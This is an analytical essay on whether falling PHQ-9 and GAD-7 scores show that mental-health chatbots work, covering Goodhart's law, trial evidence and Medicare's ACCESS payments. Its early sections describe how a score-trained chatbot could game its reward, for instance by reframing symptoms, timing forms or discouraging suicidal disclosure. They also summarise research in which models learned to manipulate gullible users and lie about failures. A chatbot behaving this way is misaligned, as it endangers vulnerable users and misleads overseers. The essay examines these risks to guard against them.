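Reframing symptoms is probably the easiest method for a chatbot to learn. Suppose it tells a few tired users, shortly before the questionnaire, that everyone is tired at this time of year. Some of them mark "several days" instead of "more than half the days", and their totals fall by a point. Training makes the remark slightly more common, and after enough rounds most users hear it. This can happen without anyone planning it or the chatbot understanding the questionnaire. In Young and colleagues' trial, a short explanation lowered PHQ-9 scores by about 2.6 points, so the potential reward is large.

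Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, and it is the plainest form of causal Goodhart. It is hard to forbid because reinterpreting one's experience is also a normal part of therapy. The same remark might relieve someone's guilt about being tired or only change how they fill in the form, and a lower score is consistent with both.

Training would also favour the items that are easiest to improve. If a user starts with 2 points on each of the PHQ-9's nine items, good advice about sleep might take 2 points off sleep, 2 off tiredness and 1 off concentration, reducing the total from 18 to 13. Hopelessness and thoughts of death may take much longer to change, so a chatbot would be rewarded more for focusing on sleep. The user would sleep better, and for some users mood would improve too, but the lower total would be weak evidence that the depression itself had improved.

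Training a system to push totals as low as possible is a problem because a score near zero may come from a healthy person or from someone clicking through the form. In Tieleman and colleagues' check of 750 users, 7.1% had given the same answer to all nine items, and such answers were most common at the two ends of the scale. A system that produced more all-zero forms would earn the highest rewards, even if it did so by presenting the questionnaire when people were in a hurry.

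A chatbot that controls when the form appears can lower scores just by asking after an encouraging conversation. Asking repeatedly has a similar effect if the company counts each user's lowest score. With a typical error of 2.4 points per questionnaire, the lowest of three totals would be about 2 points too low on average, if the errors were independent. The company would then be rewarding luck, which is called regressional Goodhart.

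The treatment of missing scores matters as much. A user whose total rises by 3 points produces a reward of −3 if they return the second form. If they leave instead, the conversation either gets a reward of 0 or is dropped from the training data. The system therefore does better when people who are getting worse leave, and it could learn to be repetitive or unhelpful with them without being instructed to drive them away.

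Evidence on who leaves is mixed. In the study that Tieleman and colleagues cite, people who did not improve left sooner. In the online therapy trial mentioned earlier, people who dropped out had been slightly more depressed (by 1.26 points on another depression scale), and 96% of them gave no reason for leaving. But in *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Adults with Mild to Moderate Depression*, people in the treatment group who were more depressed tended to stay, although the result was borderline. That study had complete depression scores for 76% of the treatment group and 97% of the control group. A company therefore can't correct for missing users by assuming that they resemble the people who dropped out of another study.

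The most dangerous thing the system could learn is to discourage disclosure. For example, a user mentions thoughts of suicide, and the chatbot replies with an emergency number and ends the conversation. The user decides it is better not to mention such thoughts and marks "not at all" on the ninth item eight weeks later. The total falls by up to 3 points, so training rewards the abrupt reply, and the company knows less about someone in danger. This could affect many people, since 60.6% of the PHQ-9 responses in Tieleman and colleagues' sample had an answer above zero on that item.

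All of this can happen without a chatbot that intends to deceive anyone. Adversarial Goodhart would involve a company that wanted good figures for its marketing, or a system capable enough to manipulate its reward deliberately. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* judged its own models too weak to do this but said later ones might be able to. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to Garrabrant's post on the four variants, objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that "regressional" stretches Goodhart's law beyond its original meaning. Both objections are reasonable, but the categories are useful here because they call for different remedies.

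### Picking the version with the best score

A company can run into Goodhart's law without training on scores, by building several versions of a chatbot and keeping the one whose users' PHQ-9 scores fall most. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, in which a measure equals the goal plus random noise, applies to this kind of selection.

Suppose the versions' real effects on depression have a standard deviation of 1 point, and their effects on reporting have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The two are independent and follow bell curves. Each version has so many users that measurement error averages out. One version's scores fall by 4 points more than average. Its expected real advantage is:

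4 × 1² / (1² + 1.5²) = 4 / 3.25 ≈ 1.2 points

The other 2.8 points come from changes in how users report their symptoms. This version also has about a 7% chance of being worse than average at treating depression. Recruiting more users would not help, because a version's effect on reporting is the same however many people use it.

The company should still choose this version if it knows nothing else, since a higher score does predict a larger benefit, but advertising the 4 points would be a mistake. A better measure would help the company both choose a version and describe its benefit accurately. About one version in 75 would score 4 points or more above average. If the standard deviation of reporting effects were 0.5 points instead of 1.5, an equally unusual version would score only 2.5 points above average, but its expected real advantage would be 2.0 points.

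This relatively mild result depends on assuming normal distributions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the same model and finds only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if extreme errors are more common than extreme real effects, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

A rare trick can have a similar effect. Suppose reporting effects are usually small, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, but one version in 50 happens to introduce the questionnaire in a way that lowers scores by a further 5 points. If a version lowers scores by 3 points more than average, its expected real advantage is about 1.9 points. If it lowers them by 6 points more than average, it almost certainly uses the trick, and its expected real advantage is 0.8 points. In that case, an unusually good result is a reason to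 read the transcripts before release.

### Experiments with user feedback

The closest experimental evidence comes from a chatbot trained to earn a thumbs-up from users rather than lower questionnaire scores. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on feedback from simulated users. In the therapy-like setting, users described a strong urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and another language model simulated how each user would rate the reply. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

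When users gave good ratings for encouragement, the chatbot began to encourage harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then made the test more realistic by having only some users reward bad advice. The descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them harmful advice while treating everyone else properly. That chatbot scored the same on standard tests for flattery and toxic language as it had before training.

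The safeguards only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the models' scores on standard tests. Having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the harm. But in a separate task where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed ticket bookings, filtering led it to talk users out of travelling instead. When the researchers let the therapy model write out its reasoning, it usually justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so a chatbot's stated concern for a user is poor evidence that it is behaving well.

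It is unclear how much of this applies to the PHQ-9. No real users took part, and the simulated users reacted immediately to a single reply, while a questionnaire reward would arrive weeks later. Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as 10 steps, but it was unstable and did not make the models significantly more harmful. The specific behaviour would probably not carry over either, because encouraging someone's drug use is unlikely to lower their depression score two months later.

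The more general finding is easier to apply because, in both cases, the reward comes from the person the chatbot is talking to, and some people are easier to influence than others. A chatbot trained on PHQ-9 change might learn which users will accept being told that their symptoms are normal, and say so only to them, so the average user's transcript would show nothing wrong.

Training does not have to make a system less safe. Schmidgall and colleagues trained a model using rewards from an automated clinical grader instead of the patient, and tested it on 256 simulated cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. The original model underestimated the urgency of acute risks in 30.5% of cases and the trained model in 12.9%. This suggests that using a reward that doesn't come from the patient can help, though 12.9% is still far too high for a system that works alone. The study did not follow any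 real patients, so it can't show whether the better interviews would have led to better health.

### Safeguards and their limits

One precaution is to have someone other than the chatbot send the questionnaire, on a fixed date and with fixed wording. The chatbot would not be given the date or mention the form, so it could not choose a good moment or prepare the user just beforehand. Eight weeks of conversation about what counts as a symptom could still affect the answers. Hiding the measure from the chatbot also gives only limited protection, because training can reward behaviour that lowers scores even if the model has no information about the questionnaire.

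Another option is to judge the system by an outcome not used in its training. Garrabrant's original post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, recommends this for regressional errors, with one measure used to choose and a second, with independent errors, used to find out how good the choice was. In the selection example, an independent second measure would on average show the real advantage of 1.2 points. A second symptom questionnaire might not be independent. If it shared half of the reporting effect, it would show about 2.6 points. Interviews by clinicians who don't know which version a person used would be better, though patients can play down their symptoms in interviews too.

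A company must also keep the second measure out of later decisions. If it keeps rejecting versions until the withheld measure looks good, it has started optimising that measure as well.

Developers can also limit how far training changes the model. Both *When Clients Stop Following* and Zhang and Ive include a penalty that grows as the system's replies become less like those of the model it started from. This is a reasonable defence against extremal problems because it keeps the system closer to behaviour that people have already observed. It offers less protection against reframing, because an ordinary chatbot might also say that everyone is tired.

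A limit on deterioration would block any version that made too many people worse, however good its average score. An average can hide serious harm. If a chatbot raised the scores of 2% of its users by 7 points, the average would rise by only 0.14 points. To apply the limit, a company would have to count the people whose scores rose by more than measurement error usually explains.

Detecting a rise in the number of users who get worse takes a lot of data. Among 1,000 people whose condition has not changed, about 25 will appear to have worsened by more than 6.7 points. If a new version pushed another 20 past that threshold, a comparison with 1,000 users of the old version would probably show the difference, provided everyone returned the form. If only 30% did, the expected counts would be about 13 for the new version and 8 for the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The limit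 should therefore also cover harm that can be detected without the questionnaire, such as emergencies and failures to respond to suicidal thoughts. Schmidgall and colleagues point out that filters on a chatbot's output cannot catch a question it failed to ask, so reviewers need to look for omissions as well as harmful replies.

Finally, a company can contact people who leave. In the example with 1,000 users, it could phone a random 100 of the 500 who never returned the second form. If most of them answered, it would learn that they had improved less than those who returned it. Someone independent should make the calls. The company should also phone some of the people who stayed and ask them the same questions, because the method of asking can change the answers.

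The reward should then use people's answers in these calls. Counting every departure as a failure would remove the incentive to drive away people who are getting worse, but it would encourage the chatbot to keep people who have recovered. Asking a sample of those who leave how they are can distinguish the two groups.

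## Score change as evidence that a chatbot works

If the average PHQ-9 score of a chatbot's users falls from 15 to 12 in eight weeks, the company can't tell whether the chatbot caused the drop without knowing what the average would have been otherwise. Scores often fall anyway, for several reasons.

### Why scores fall without treatment

Regression to the mean is the tendency for unusually high or low scores to be followed by scores closer to the average. A PHQ-9 score reflects a person's usual level of symptoms, how the last fortnight went, and measurement error. People with high scores are more likely than others to have had a bad fortnight or an error that raised their total, and neither will fully repeat itself. If the average and spread of scores in the population stay the same, the expected second score is:

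population mean + retest correlation × (first score − population mean)

With a population mean of 8, a first score of 15 and a retest correlation of 0.7, the expected second score is 8 + 0.7 × 7, or 12.9, a fall of 2.1 points without treatment. Someone who starts at 3 should rise to 4.5, so the population's average does not improve. The expected fall is larger when the correlation is weaker, and the correlation tends to weaken over time. For a first score of 15, the expected fall is 1.1 points at a correlation of 0.84, which is the PHQ-9's over a couple of days, and 3.5 points at 0.5.

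Regression to the mean also produces apparent recoveries when a service counts everyone whose score falls from 10 or more to below 10 as recovered. The table uses the same mean of 8 and correlation of 0.7, and assumes that scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points.

| First PHQ-9 score | Expected second score | Chance of scoring below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.4 | 51% |
| 13 | 11.5 | 32% |
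| 15 | 12.9 | 21% |
| 20 | 16.4 | 5% |

A service can therefore report a high recovery rate by enrolling people who are only just above the cut-off. Even when starting scores are known, a recovery rate can sound more impressive than the average change. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of the chatbot Kai in which users' average GAD-7 score fell by 0.9 points. Yet 56.5% of the users who started at 10 or more finished below 10, though some of them would have done so without Kai.

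Some chatbot users recover for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Exams end, people leave bad jobs for better ones, and many episodes of depression pass on their own. People also tend to look for help when they feel worst, so their first score often comes from a low point.

Expectation can lower scores in two ways. A person who believes an app will help may feel more hopeful, which is a benefit, though any convincing app might provide it. They may also report milder symptoms to encourage the people who supplied the app, even if their symptoms haven't changed.

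Finally, the people who leave may differ from those who stay. *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence chatbots on mental health & well-being* (Nyakhar and Wang, 2025) reviewed nine studies of students and found dropout rates of up to 61%. Eight of the nine reported a significant improvement, but only two were of good quality and three had no control group. The largest effect in the review, a gain in well-being of 2.79 standard deviations after a week with a social robot, came from one of the three uncontrolled studies. No effect in the five randomised trials was larger than 0.83. The studies measured different outcomes, but such a wide gap is still a good reason to distrust the uncontrolled results.

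### Large services without a control group

*Predictors and Correlates of Depression and Anxiety Symptom Trajectories*, by McAlister, Baez and colleagues, analysed the records of 365,741 adults who used Rula Health, a US company that connects people with human therapists by video. Within 12 visits, the average PHQ-9 score fell from 9.41 to 6.37 and the average GAD-7 score from 9.45 to 6.50. The study did not test chatbots, but it shows that even a very large sample does little to establish whether a treatment works when there is no comparison group.

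With so many people, chance is no longer a plausible explanation for the fall, but regression to the mean and natural recovery still are. Their contribution is hard to estimate because nobody knows which population the patients effectively came from. If that population's average PHQ-9 score was 8, regression to the mean would account for 0.4 of the 3 points, assuming a retest correlation of 0.7. If the average was 3, about what Shoshani and colleagues cite for young adults, it would account for 1.9 points. These estimates are rough because the formula assumes that patients were selected by their scores, while people usually seek therapy for several reasons.

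PHQ-9 scores fell by about 0.72 points per visit over the first five visits and by 0.02 per visit after that. McAlister and colleagues describe the later change as continued improvement, but seven visits at that rate add up to only 0.14 points. A steep early fall followed by almost no change could mean that therapy works quickly, but regression to the mean would produce a similar curve.

When someone left before the twelfth visit, the researchers used their last available score. This is better than leaving those people out, but it assumes their scores stayed the same after they left. A patient who had improved slightly by the second visit, then left and became much worse, would still count as slightly improved.

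Chatbot companies sometimes compare heavy users with light users instead of using a control group. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* announces results for the "Limbic Layer", software that guides a general-purpose language model in delivering cognitive behavioural therapy, which aims to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. The company analysed 19,674 transcripts from nearly 9,000 users in the US and UK. Users with the highest exposure to the software had a recovery rate of 51.7%, compared with 32.8% for those with less exposure.

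The press release doesn't define recovery or the exposure groups. If recovery meant moving from a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more to below 10, a difference in starting scores could produce most of the gap between the groups. In the earlier table, people who start at 10 have a 51% chance of "recovering" without treatment, compared with 32% for people who start at 13. There is no evidence that Limbic's groups differed in this way, but the comparison needs to rule it out.

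Time could also produce a gap, because users who stayed longer had more time to recover naturally. The data contain only about two transcripts per user, so a few extra sessions may have been enough for someone to count as highly exposed. Improvement could also lead to more use, since someone who starts to feel better may find it easier to keep using the software. Limbic could address these problems by giving the software to a random half of new users first and comparing both halves after the same number of weeks.

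Comparing heavier users with lighter users can also make a chatbot look harmful. Yesil Science's *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of a maternal health chatbot in which heavier users slept longer but were more anxious. Anxious people may have turned to the chatbot more often, or talking to it may have made users worry more. A company that accepts such comparisons when they are favourable should also accept this unfavourable one. The randomised comparison found almost no difference in anxiety between people with and without access.

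### What the randomised trials found

Random assignment makes the groups similar on average before treatment starts, so regression to the mean and natural recovery should affect them equally. In *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 76 people waiting for NHS therapy to receive the chatbot Wysa or not. Over 12 weeks, PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.62 points in the Wysa group and by 2.59 in the control group. Without a control group, the entire 2.62-point drop could have been attributed to Wysa.

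Without the control group, Wysa could have advertised a fall of 2.6 points. Both groups received usual care, including an average of almost six therapy sessions, which may have produced some of the improvement. But the trial was too small to show that Wysa is useless. The researchers needed 393 people to detect a 2-point difference and had complete data for only 46, because recruitment was slow and 30 participants were lost.

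Therabot, which is better known, uses generative AI to compose its own replies. Dartmouth's announcement, *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), called its trial the first of a therapy chatbot of this kind. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, recruited 210 adults through advertisements on Meta's platforms, gave 106 of them Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list. The announcement gives the trial's size as 106, which counts only the Therabot group. Participants had depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, so the evidence on any one condition comes from only part of the sample.

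Dartmouth reported significant improvements in symptoms among users of its chatbot, Therabot. The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental-health research, explains that Therabot prompted users daily for four weeks, after which they could continue without prompts. People on the waiting list knew they had no chatbot and received no daily encouragement. The trial therefore tested Therabot together with the prompts and participants' expectations, and a cheaper app with the same reminders might have achieved some of the benefit.

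The Kai trial by Shoshani and colleagues had a second comparison group as well as a waiting list. The researchers randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli university students to Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. These were the average GAD-7 scores:

| Group | At the start | After 12 weeks | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 6.18 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.53 |
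| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 8.78 |

Kai's advantage at 12 weeks was about 2.1 points, more than half of which came from the other groups becoming more anxious. A before-and-after study of Kai alone would have found a fall of only 0.9 points, so leaving out a control group can also make a treatment look worse than it is. The students may have been in a more stressful part of the year by week 12. But group therapy oddly did no better than waiting, and some students' disappointment at not getting the chatbot may explain part of Kai's advantage.

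The results table counts all 977 students at 12 weeks but only 629 three months later. Complete data after 12 weeks would be unusually good for this field, so it matters whether any of those scores were estimates. Dropout threatens the later result less than it might seem. Among the students who remained, Kai users scored 2.0 points lower on the GAD-7 than the waiting-list group. If Kai had made no difference to those who left, the average benefit across all students would be 1.3 points. That benefit would disappear only if the missing students had done about 3.6 points worse with Kai than without it.

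A second paper, Shoshani's *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026), reports very similar results. The trial had 995 students, and anxiety scores were 2.15 points better with Kai than with no treatment and 2.17 points better than with group therapy, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. The two papers may report the same experiment, because both used group therapy and a registration for Kai, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing*, describes one experiment with group therapy and another with individual therapy. The second paper shouldn't be counted as an independent replication without checking whether the samples overlap. Shoshani is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, according to HCPLive, so a trial by researchers with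 no connection to the company would be stronger evidence than a third from the same team.

Results for new mothers are weaker. *Woebot for Postpartum Mood and Anxiety* (Ajayi, Kueper and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of the chatbot Woebot with a waiting list. Among the 97 participants who had depressive symptoms at the start, PHQ-8 scores fell by 0.7 points with Woebot and did not change without it. The trial was too small to test effectiveness properly because the sponsor ended enrolment well short of the planned 450 people. An earlier two-week trial of 70 students, *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017), had looked more promising. The average PHQ-9 score of the students with Woebot fell by 3.2 points, from 14.3.

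The maternal health trial that Yesil Science describes had 400 participants from racial or ethnic minority groups, all pregnant or caring for a young baby. Half received access to the chatbot, and the other half received a children's book every month. After a year, the chatbot group's GAD-7 scores were 0.10 points higher and its PHQ-9 scores were 0.23 points lower. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

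The table compares depression results across the trials that give enough detail. A negative number favours the chatbot. The interval for Woebot is estimated by assuming that the 97 people were split about evenly between the groups.

| Chatbot and sample | Comparison | Time | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai, 977 students | Waiting list | 12 weeks | −1.91 (−2.55 to −1.26) |
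| Kai, same trial | Group therapy | 12 weeks | −0.65 (−1.30 to −0.01) |
| Wysa, 46 patients | Waiting list, with usual care | 12 weeks | 0.28 (−2.82 to 3.37) |
| Woebot, 97 new mothers | Waiting list | 8 weeks | −0.7 (−2.4 to 1.0) |
| Maternal health chatbot, 400 people | Children's books | 12 months | −0.23 (−1.05 to 0.59) |

Only Kai clearly lowered depression scores, and only when compared with a waiting list. Its smaller advantage over group therapy did not meet the trial's stricter test for statistical significance. The intervals for Wysa and Woebot include both a useful benefit and some harm. The maternal health result is more informative because it makes an average benefit of much more than 1 point unlikely.

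That result should not count heavily against therapy chatbots, though. The trial tested a maternal health chatbot and required participants to be pregnant or have a baby, but not to have symptoms. People with few symptoms can't improve much. *Rosie en Español, a Chatbot-Delivered Intervention for Spanish-Speaking, US-Based Latina Mothers*, a 30-person pilot that also used children's books as the comparison, reported low baseline scores in both groups.

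### What a comparison group can and cannot remove

Defenders of the questionnaires can reply, largely correctly, that a well-designed trial deals with most of these problems without a perfect measure. If everyone's PHQ-9 score is 2 points too high, or falls by 2 points through regression to the mean, the difference between randomly assigned groups stays the same.

The choice of comparison group determines how much of the score change from causes other than the chatbot is removed. An active comparator gives the other group an activity that seems about as likely to help as the chatbot. This invented example shows where falls in PHQ-9 scores might come from in three groups.

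| Source of the fall | Chatbot | Active comparator | Waiting list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression to the mean | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Natural recovery | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Expectation | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Chatbot changes how users answer | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chatbot's own effect on depression | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total fall | 5.9 | 4.1 | 3.1 |

A study of the chatbot alone would show a fall of 5.9 points. The chatbot's estimated effect would be 2.8 points in a trial with a waiting list and 1.8 points in a trial with the active comparator. Its actual effect on depression is 1 point. The estimate from the trial with the active comparator still includes the 0.8-point reporting effect, because that effect occurs only in the chatbot group.

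This kind of reporting effect is plausible for Kai, which teaches users about mental health and asks about their mood every day. Kai's 2.1-point advantage in anxiety is smaller than the effect of the short explanation in Young and colleagues' trial.

However, Shoshani and colleagues also measured symptoms of post-traumatic stress, which fell by similar amounts in all three groups. If Kai had made its users more inclined to give cheerful answers, those scores should have fallen further in the Kai group too. This is evidence against a general reporting effect, although the scores started low and had little room to fall. It does not rule out a change in how users judged worry or tension in particular.

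A good active comparator is hard to find. In the maternal health trial, the comparison group received a children's book every month. The books gave parents a reason to stay in the study, but few would expect them to relieve anxiety. That difference in expectations should have favoured the chatbot, which makes the lack of any benefit more convincing. If the chatbot had done better, the same difference would have been a serious weakness.

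Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, used a more demanding design, randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ChatGPT or assessment only. ChatGPT is a sensible comparison because people already use it for emotional support, and including it tests whether the therapeutic design adds anything. If the two chatbots perform equally well, both may work or neither may, and the assessment-only group helps to show which is true.

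### Rating conversations instead of patients

Some developers ask experts to rate the chatbot's sessions instead of using patients' scores, as Limbic did in the main part of its study. Human therapists, ordinary language models and models with the company's software, the Limbic Layer, held conversations with 227 participants. CBT-trained clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Of the AI-powered sessions, 74.3% scored higher than the top 10% of human sessions. Adding the Limbic Layer raised scores by an average of 43% on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which assesses how well a therapist carries out CBT.

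This is much stronger evidence than the company's recovery figures because participants were randomly assigned and the raters were blinded, but it shows only that the sessions looked like good CBT to clinicians. Whether people became less depressed depends on what they did afterwards, and a language model may easily produce text with every feature on a rating scale. Participants' own scores for the AI and the human therapists did not differ significantly, so whatever impressed the clinicians was less apparent to the people receiving the therapy.

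Evaluations also depend on what raters look for. HealthDay's *AI Therapist?* (2026) reports on a Brown University study in which trained peer counsellors held practice sessions with language models prompted to act as therapists. Three licensed psychologists reviewed the replies and identified 15 ethical risks, including reinforcing harmful beliefs and mishandling suicidal thoughts. This does not contradict Limbic's results, since the Brown team tested general models with prompts and Limbic tested added software. But an average quality score cannot establish safety, because a session can be good CBT on average and still contain a dangerous reply.

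Simulated patients let researchers examine many more conversations. In *Development, Validation and AI Chatbot Evaluation of the Adolescent Mental Health AI* (2026), four chatbots talked with simulated adolescents who differed in sex, diagnosis and severity. Three language models then checked the replies for content that clinical guidelines recommend. The chatbots included more of this content for anxiety than for depression, and more for moderate than for severe cases. Developers can use these results to find where replies are weakest without exposing distressed teenagers to bad ones.

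A developer could also have the simulated patient complete the PHQ-9 before and after a chat, but any change in score would be hard to interpret as a treatment effect. Half an hour of conversation can't change how someone slept the week before, so an accurate simulated patient should give almost the same answers both times. A large fall would suggest that the model's answers reflected the character's current mood, or an expectation that people feel better after therapy.

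Such a test could still help find harm. If simulated patients became more hopeless after talking to one version of a chatbot but not another, the developer should read those transcripts before releasing that version. The comparison would need several patient models, since the result could depend on the model, as Lin's ratings did. Even consistent results would only predict how people might react, and could not show that anyone had recovered.

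### Outcomes, harms and follow-up

Trials can test most directly whether a lower score reflects better health by using measures that depend less on how a person reads the form. Clinicians could interview a random sample of participants without knowing which group each person is in. Trials could also record missed days of work or study and ask about daily functioning.

Functioning does not always improve along with symptoms. HealthDay's *Self-Led, Digital Intervention Lowers Anxiety During Pregnancy* (2026) describes a trial in which 268 participants received either an online programme, which was not a chatbot, or usual care. The programme lowered GAD-7 scores by 1.5 points relative to usual care but made no clear difference to functioning. The uncertainty range included a modest benefit, so the programme may have helped people function slightly better, but the trial does not show that it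 did.

To test directly for a reporting effect, a trial could end by asking both groups to fill in the PHQ-9 for the same imaginary person, such as the contented oversleeper in Panayiotou and colleagues' survey. If chatbot users gave that person lower scores than the comparison group did, they would have learned to use the form differently. Researchers could also ask participants separately how often each symptom occurred and how much it bothered them.

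Follow-up needs to continue after the effects of reminders and novelty have worn off. In the pregnancy trial, the difference in PHQ-9 scores was 0.8 points at eight weeks and 0.2 at 36 weeks. A year would be a reasonable minimum for a company that claims lasting benefits, with participants paid for completing the forms whether or not they use the chatbot. Samples also need to be larger. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 565 people with complete data in each group, including when the trial compares two versions of a chatbot. A trial that lost a third of its participants would have to start with about 850 per group.

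Trials need to count harms separately in each group, including suicide attempts, emergency visits and people whose scores rose by more than measurement error would usually explain. Even a trial as large as Kai's is too small to rule out rare harms. If none of its 329 chatbot users had attempted suicide, the true rate during the trial could still have been almost 1 in 100.

The people at greatest risk are also missing from some of these trials. Meinert and colleagues excluded people with suicidal thoughts or questionnaire scores above 15, and Ajayi and colleagues excluded anyone who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. These were sensible precautions, but most of the PHQ-9 responses in Tieleman and colleagues' sample of Ash users included some thoughts of death or self-harm. A company with users like these can't rely on trials that excluded them. It needs to monitor all its users and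 have clinicians review serious incidents, including those involving people who have stopped filling in the forms.

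## Paying providers for lower scores

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, has begun paying for mental-health care according to how much each patient's PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores change. It does not compare these changes with changes in anyone else's scores. The payments are part of a ten-year test called ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), which started on July 5, 2026. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, designed ACCESS for organisations that treat chronic conditions with technology such as apps, remote monitoring and video visits. One of its four tracks covers depression and anxiety.

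### Who can enrol

CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* sets out the rules for joining. The behavioural-health track is open to people in Original Medicare who have depression, anxiety or both, but not to people in Medicare Advantage, which private insurers run. The provider must confirm the condition through its own assessment, another clinician's referral or the patient's records.

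A provider earns the full first-year rate only for patients who score 10 or more on at least one of the two questionnaires. Patients who score below 10 on both can join at a lower rate if a provider has referred them and they have a documented history of depression in the past 18 months.

CMS excludes people with suicidal or homicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, bipolar I disorder, severe eating disorders or moderate to severe dementia, among others. These are sensible limits for care that may come mostly from an app. However, CMS also excludes patients from a provider's results if they become ineligible during the year. If CMS applied that rule to someone who developed suicidal thoughts after enrolling, the provider's success rate would not reflect one of the worst outcomes of treatment.

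### What counts as success

CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, which covers the period to the end of 2027, sets a fall in scores as the target only for patients who start at 10 or more. News coverage and legal summaries usually describe the target simply as a fall in scores, often 5 points on the PHQ-9 or 4 on the GAD-7.

| Starting score | PHQ-9 target | GAD-7 target |
|---|---|---|
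| 10 or more | Fall of at least 5 points | Fall of at least 4 points |
| Below 10 | Final score below 10 | Final score below 10 |

Every patient fills in both questionnaires and has to meet both targets. Someone who starts above 10 can't meet a target just by getting below 10. A patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 11 to 8 misses the target, while one whose score falls from 24 to 19 meets it, even though 19 is only one point below the severe range. A patient can also count as a success while getting worse on one questionnaire. For example, the provider gets credit if a patient's GAD-7 score falls from 14 to 10 while their PHQ-9 score rises from 2 to 9.

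The drops CMS requires on both scales are smaller than the reliable-change thresholds given earlier (6.7 points for the PHQ-9 and 5.7 for the GAD-7). CMS describes its targets as the minimum clinically meaningful change, which is a different standard from reliable change. A 5-point drop may well matter to a patient, but measurement error alone would produce a drop that large in about 7% of patients whose condition hadn't changed.

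The timing rules add to this problem. A provider has 60 days after enrolment to submit the first scores. It can submit the final ones at any time from day 185 to day 425, and an early success still counts if the patient later gets worse. Suppose a provider gives the PHQ-9 three times in that window and submits the first score that meets the target. If the errors are independent, the share of unchanged patients who pass rises from 7% to about 16%.

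A missing final score counts as a failure, and so does a patient who leaves or loses contact. This is one of the design's best features, because a provider can't improve its results by driving away patients who are doing badly. But since a missing score costs the provider no more than a bad one, it has a financial reason to seek the final form from patients who seem better but not from the others.

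Providers must also submit patients' answers to the Patient Global Impression of Change, a single question on which patients rate how much they have improved or worsened since treatment began. Any answer satisfies the rule. CMS plans to use the answers to check whether the required drops in PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores match improvements that patients notice.

CMS's documents conflict on whether providers must submit a third questionnaire, the World Health Organization's WHODAS 2.0, which covers everyday functioning. The request for applications and a copy of CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* list it as required, while the payment document makes it optional until the end of 2027. CMS's *Financial Structure and Clinical Performance Webinar* (2026) also calls it optional. Greenberg Traurig's *Behavioral Health Law Ledger* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, points out the conflict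 and suggests that providers follow CMS's current guidance and their own contracts. The payment document is more specific and probably settles the matter for now. In either case, no payment currently depends on whether a patient's everyday functioning improves.

### What a provider earns

The maximum payment is $180 per patient in the first year and $90 in a follow-on year. Medicare pays 80% of this, or $144 in the first year, and the patient owes the rest unless the provider waives it. Medicare pays $12 a month for the first six months and withholds the other $72 until the year ends.

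How much of the $72 a provider then receives depends on the share of all its patients who met their targets. At 50% or more, it receives everything. Below 50%, Medicare's payment for the year is:

$144 × (success rate ÷ 50%)

A provider with a 40% success rate therefore ends up with about $115 per patient. The reduction cannot exceed half, so a provider with a success rate of 25% or below keeps the $72 it has already received. However, CMS can expel providers whose results are too poor.

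For a provider with 100 patients and a success rate between 25% and 50%, one more success raises the rate by one percentage point and the total payment by 2% of $14,400, or $288. That is twice what Medicare pays for a patient's whole year of care. Successes above 50% add nothing to the payment, but a provider just below that threshold has a strong reason to look for patients whose scores have fallen by 4 points and need to fall by one more.

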